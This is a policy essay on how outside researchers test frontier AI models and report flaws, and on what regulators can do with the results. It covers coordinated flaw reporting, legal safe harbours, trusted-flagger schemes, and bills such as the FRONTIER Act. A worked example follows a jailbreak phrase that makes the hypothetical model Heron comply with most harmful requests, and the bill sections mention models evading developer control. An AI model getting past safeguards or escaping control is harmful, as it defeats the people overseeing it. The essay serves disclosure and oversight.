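In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. The plan also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

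The amendment lets ministers authorise testers but does not itself authorise anyone. A charity that began testing without that authorisation could still face prosecution. The plan also permits tests without requiring developers to submit their models, so a developer can avoid learning what a test would find by not submitting its model. Limiting the work to a few approved bodies is easier to defend here than for other kinds of testing, because each successful test creates material that testers must keep secure or destroy.

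### One report for every affected developer

Looking for most flaws is legal, but researchers often do not know whom to tell about them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy, proposes a system for reporting flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that also affects others.

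The paper recommends a standard flaw report, so that recipients can compare and sort what they receive. Each developer would also run a disclosure programme with published rules and protect researchers who follow them. A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the reports to everyone who needs them. Heron's phrase might go through the system like this:

1. The researchers read the developer's testing rules and stop once they have enough evidence. They do not need to collect hundreds of working attack plans to prove that Heron will write them.
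2. They fill in a flaw report with the model version, the times of the tests, the phrase, instructions for reproducing the result and the developer's policy that Heron's answers violate. They add that Heron answered 164 of 200 harmful requests with the phrase and three of 200 without it.
3. The centre checks how urgent the report is and whether the flaw is likely to affect other models.
4. It sends the report to Heron's developer, the makers of similar models, and companies that host those models or build products on them. If the flaw could help someone attack critical infrastructure, a government agency gets a copy too.
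5. The centre sets a date for publication, perhaps 60 days away. Heron's developer finds that its first fix also blocks harmless questions and asks for two more weeks, and the centre helps the two sides agree on a new date.
6. The researchers publish their findings, and other teams can check whether the fix works.

The figures in step 2 make the report much more useful than a screenshot. A model may give a bad answer once by chance, and an engineer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal may close the case. With the figures, the engineer knows to try the prompt more than once.

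Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the phrase, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 45 per cent with 30. The centre could reduce the danger by first telling the companies that can fix the flaw, then telling the rest once a fix is ready. Delay is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

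Many companies offer researchers only an email address for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel want a reporting interface that lets researchers stay anonymous and still answer the developer's questions. They also recommend "flaw bounties", modelled on the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who find security holes. Existing bounty programmes that include AI often cover only security, so a researcher who showed that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might earn nothing.

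If a developer paid the same bounty for every kind of flaw, it would mostly get jailbreaks, because they are quick to demonstrate. Showing that a model gives worse advice to one ethnic group may take months and thousands of prompts.

Governments could encourage this without running the centre themselves. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper recommends that governments favour AI systems open to third-party evaluation when they buy. Companies that ignore emails from academics may take a condition in a government contract more seriously.

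### From an open letter to a safe harbour

Researchers asked for protection before they had a detailed plan for reporting. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024 more than 350 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside evaluators. Three months later Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few of the companies had kept their promise. Researchers who broke the companies' terms of service still risked account bans and possibly lawsuits.

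In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But getting a chatbot to encourage self-harm does not necessarily count as "security research". HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, asked the department how the policy applied to AI. Without further guidance, the company wrote its own terms, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports.

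HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

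These promises cover only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the terms and runs its customer chatbot on Heron, whose developer has not adopted them. A researcher who gets past the chatbot's safeguards has the bank's permission, but Heron's developer could still object to an attack on its model. The bank would have to support the researcher, but it could not make the developer drop its complaint. It also could not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, though its permission would help the defence.

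The largest developers keep more control over outside research. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through applications and decides which researchers get which work, sometimes as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability and to notify the company before telling anyone else. Both rules have sensible purposes, but a researcher who finds a flaw affecting four companies could have to negotiate four publication dates under four sets of rules.

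Voluntary promises tend to come from the companies that least need to make them. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they would not change their policies unless the government made them. A law could bind these companies, and it would protect researchers even if a company changed its mind after an embarrassing finding. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to include AI platforms in a proposed safe harbour for research on social media. They also wanted the Defense Department's bounty programme for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security holes.

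### Can researchers' protection help attackers?

A company cannot easily tell a researcher's prompts from a criminal's. Both may ask Heron for working attack code, and a criminal whom the company has blocked could claim to be doing research. Even an honest researcher may end up with dangerous material on a poorly secured laptop.

Klyman and colleagues reply that testing creates no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This goes too far, since an adversary might take a year to find a flaw that a careless researcher publishes tomorrow. Their better reply is that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. Developers could make those rules easier to enforce by asking researchers to register the accounts they test from. A criminal whose account was blocked could not then claim to have been doing research, although some researchers would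 object to telling a company in advance that they were examining its product.

### Who gets to be trusted?

Any system that prioritises some people's reports can favour the well connected. Radel-Cormann reports that a Commission study found 47 voluntary flagger schemes alongside the official one, 31 of them run by platforms, and that flaggers often got into these schemes because of their reputation. AI research has a similar problem. According to Klyman and colleagues, research groups with direct connections to AI companies do much of the work on those companies' models, while less connected researchers may not want to risk breaking the terms of service.

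Public criteria make the choice fairer but can still exclude small organisations. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, warned in *How to protect fundamental rights when appointing Trusted Flaggers* (2023) that the reporting duties would weigh most heavily on small groups, especially those that work with marginalised people. It also opposed giving trusted flagger status to copyright holders because of their history of false claims. In its draft guidelines, the Commission would let copyright holders qualify but asks regulators to examine commercial applicants more closely, according to Brandstätter's *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* (2026).

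A coordination centre for AI flaws could rank reports partly by their evidence instead of by who sent them. A student who showed that a jailbreak worked in 164 of 200 attempts would go ahead of a famous laboratory that sent one screenshot. Someone would still have to repeat the test, because a dishonest reporter can invent the figures. A record of accurate reports would be a fair reason to check a sender's next report sooner.

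### Does flagging lead to censorship?

Critics of the DSA have called trusted flaggers an opinion police. Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, answered in Deutsche Telekom's *Josephine Ballon from HateAid* (2024) that flaggers have no "magic delete button" and that platforms make the decisions. HateAid had already applied for trusted flagger status when she spoke, and later received it.

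Her answer is legally correct but incomplete. A platform can become liable for illegal content once it knows about it, so deleting a borderline post may be cheaper than defending it. But platforms do not treat every trusted notice as an order, since the German consumer federation had to complain about Google.

The danger is greater when a government flags content. Tech Policy Press reports that Facebook removed drill rap videos after a referral from London's Metropolitan Police, and that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, overturned the decision. The draft guidelines recommend that authorities that can order removals not also be trusted flaggers. EFF and Article 19 (2026), two groups that defend free expression, support that separation. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* points out that this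 leaves a gap, because a police unit without that power may still be investigating the person whose post it flags.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor social media and seek trusted-flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue removal orders. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw the proposal, because platforms would treat the agency's notices as orders. The Commission says its plan respects the difference between notices and orders. But the objection is strong, because the proposed monitoring also covers disinformation, much of which is legal.

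Flaggers can also become targets. According to heise online, the United States imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists, and opponents defamed REspect!, Germany's first trusted flagger. Anonymous reporting could protect an individual AI researcher from similar attacks, but an organisation with official status has to appear on a public list.

Flaw reports about AI models could raise the same censorship problem. If "flaw" covers any untrustworthy answer, an official could report that a chatbot is too critical of the government's border policy and ask for a correction. Retraining a model changes the answers all its users get, and they may never notice, whereas removing a post affects only one text. A coordination centre could guard against this by requiring each report to name the published policy that the model violated and publishing every government request along with the developer's response.

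## What can governments do when a test or report reveals a danger?

A developer can ignore a flaw report, however good the evidence. If the flaw is dangerous, someone with legal authority then has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a government institute finds that the hypothetical model Heron will attack company networks and that its safeguards don't prevent this. Officials have six possible responses, listed here from weakest to strongest:

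1. Publish: the institute releases its finding, and customers decide whether to keep using Heron.
2. Ask for changes: officials privately request better safeguards, and the developer may refuse.
3. Order a correction: a regulator sets a deadline for the new safeguards, and missing it breaks the law.
4. Fine: the developer pays for breaking a rule, but can go on selling Heron.
5. Restrict or withdraw: the regulator limits Heron to approved customers or takes it off the market.
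6. Seek a court order: a judge tells the developer to stop, and managers who defy the judge can go to jail.

Publication has little legal force, but news that Heron attacks networks might cost its developer more than a small fine would. Criminals would also learn from the news which model to try.

### What the current laws allow

| Authority | Can it order a correction? | Largest fine | Can it stop a model? | Use by early December 2026 |
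|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | Requests for information; no announced fine or restriction |
| California, under SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | No | No known penalty |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No | None, because the Act starts on 1 January 2027 |
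| UK AISI | No | None | No | Tests and advice |
| US federal government | Not under any frontier AI law | None under any frontier AI law | Yes, through export controls | Two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026 |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office can try to negotiate before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make a provider's promises binding.

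The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, it is 7.5 per cent. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine.

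American state penalties are far smaller. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue needs about ten minutes to bring in enough revenue to pay California's $1 million penalty, and about half an hour for New York's $3 million. One event may involve several violations, but even ten penalties at New York's maximum would cost that developer only about five hours' revenue.

The states also punish a narrow range of conduct. According to the National Law Review (2026), New York's attorney general can seek these penalties from a large developer that fails to publish required documents or report an incident, makes certain misleading statements, or breaks its own safety framework. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day covers failures in registration filings. If Heron's developer announced that Heron could attack networks and released it anyway, the state could seek these penalties only if the release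 broke the developer's own framework.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why the state laws are so mild. The most interventionist bills failed, and those that passed mostly require what the leading companies already do.

When a test reveals a danger, UK AISI can warn the developer and brief ministers. It cannot impose penalties, and Britain has no frontier AI law for ministers to enforce.

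### Which powers governments have used

The US government used export controls, which were meant for something else, to make Anthropic cut off access to two frontier models on 12 June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that access returned the next day.

Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. They let the US government act fast, but they don't require officials to show that a model has reached a published level of danger or to say when a restriction will end. Companies also have little chance of challenging them in court. These features would make it easier for a government to punish a company it disliked.

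The Commission has so far only sent letters. Before fining a provider, it would have to investigate and give the provider a chance to respond. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act became enforceable.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on older laws that were not written for AI, not on SB 53. The state may get more from the older laws because they let a court order a defendant to change its conduct, while SB 53 allows only monetary penalties.

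### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind the bill. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget threshold would include companies that have little revenue yet.

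Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could then block the model's release or use only under these conditions:

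- The danger is foreseeable and imminent.
- It threatens more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a halt.

No other federal department or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

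The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met these conditions, because it was over before OpenAI identified its agents. The department would have needed evidence that a much worse attack was about to happen.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports safety advocates' two main complaints about the draft: evaluators could certify themselves, and the government would find it harder to block a model than under the rival FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. CNA reports that he nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. Anthropic called the wording of the section on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to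 rewrite it.

The requirement for a judge is easier to defend than the lack of licences. The administration that suspended Anthropic's models in June had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. A developer with that history has good reason to want someone independent to examine the evidence, and a rival that fell out with the next administration would have the same reason.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the draft contained. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out compulsory tests, which answers part of Bullock's complaint. Under his proposal, the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. As the proposal is described,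 the government wouldn't need proof that a disaster is imminent.

Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that followed all the rules could still be liable for harm.

### The FRONTIER Act and other rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill builds on their June discussion draft, keeping the licensed auditors and adding an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could restrict or suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a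 new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Under FRONTIER, then, an urgent halt can come before the legal argument, while under Anthropic's draft the argument comes first. The evaluator's 72 hours also start at different times under the two bills. Suppose an evaluator concludes on day 10 of a 40-day assessment that Heron is about to cause a disaster. Under FRONTIER, the 72 hours start when the evaluator reaches that conclusion, so the deadline would be day 13. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator could wait until day 43, three days after the assessment ends.

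A developer that violated an emergency order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation that lasted the whole of a 45-day order. Wilful violation would also be a crime.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is vaguer about when the secretary may act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Officials could argue that a model able to help build a biological weapon poses a present risk from the day its developer finishes it, even if nobody has tried to misuse it. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. The bill's reporting duty is much wider, since it covers a loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, points out that the government would see a lot but could act only on very large events.

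A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and require government approval before a company developed or released certain advanced models. A new federal department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

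Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill. Newsquawk, a financial news service, cites a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic delayed the bill. The disagreements were reportedly over whether the Commerce Department should have a lasting power to seek court orders or whether developers should only have to disclose risks.

### Federal override of state laws

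FRONTIER, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its broader override of state laws. A weak federal law can leave the public worse off if it replaces stronger state laws and Congress then takes years to improve it.

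One argument for a single national rule is partly about cost. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small businesses. This argument is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier models, whose developers can afford to comply with three similar state laws. Arnold and Amdur (2026) give a better reason in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, arguing that AI is central to national security and foreign relations. For example, California could hardly manage a crisis in which an American AI agent was attacking Chinese hospitals.

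President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original.

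In November Trahan began rewriting FRONTIER so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. But officials or judges would have to decide which of two laws is weaker. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered escapes that caused no harm. Each law would then be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid the problem by letting states add duties but not remove federal ones.

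Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

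The other side considers even Amodei's latest proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply that Congress must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban would remove the need to prove that a particular model was about to cause disaster, but someone would still have to test models to find out which ones the ban covered.

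### Should the body that tests also punish?

In California and New York, one office receives incident reports and another, the attorney general's, goes to court. In the EU, the Commission can fine model providers, and its own AI Office receives reports and evaluates models. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would receive reports, license auditors and halt models, but the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce most of the fines.

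People are more candid when the body that gathers information is separate from the one that imposes penalties, which is why NASA, not the FAA, collects American pilots' reports of their mistakes. A developer that expects a test to lead to a fine may send lawyers to meet the testers instead of the engineers who understand the model.

Testing and enforcement also require different skills. A good tester looks for unexpected behaviour and admits uncertainty, while a prosecutor builds a case that a specific rule was broken. If one body does both, it may hesitate to publish later test results that undermine a fine it has already imposed.

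UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos while the Commission was still waiting for access, which fits the argument for separation. This is weak evidence, though, because the institute also had more experience testing Anthropic's models, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce its powers.

Combining the roles of tester and regulator saves time. If Heron were spreading through hospital networks, every handover between offices would take hours, and each new official would have to understand the evidence before acting on it. A regulator also needs testers to judge whether a correction works. And a developer may take a tester's warning more seriously if the tester has the power to act on it. Whether developers follow UK AISI's advice depends on their goodwill or their fear of bad publicity.

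Having a separate office issue fines may do less to make developers candid than its supporters hope, because a suspension can cost much more than a fine. If Heron brought in all of its developer's $2 billion yearly revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost about $247 million, more than 80 times New York's largest penalty for a repeat violation. The developer could have a strong reason to hide a bad result even from testers who can't fine anyone, if they must report it to an official who can suspend the model.

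Lawmakers could limit this problem by choosing what testers must pass on. An institute could discuss ordinary weaknesses with the developer in confidence and refer only imminent dangers to a separate office. That office could halt a model for a few days on its own authority but would need a judge's approval to extend the halt. FRONTIER's rule that the secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions would also help, since a company that already had a working fix would lose less revenue. Lawmakers could reserve fines for companies that hide dangers or defy orders.

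An institute that relies on developers for access would still be tempted to say that a danger is not imminent. A legal deadline for referrals, with occasional outside checks of the cases it did not refer, would make that harder.
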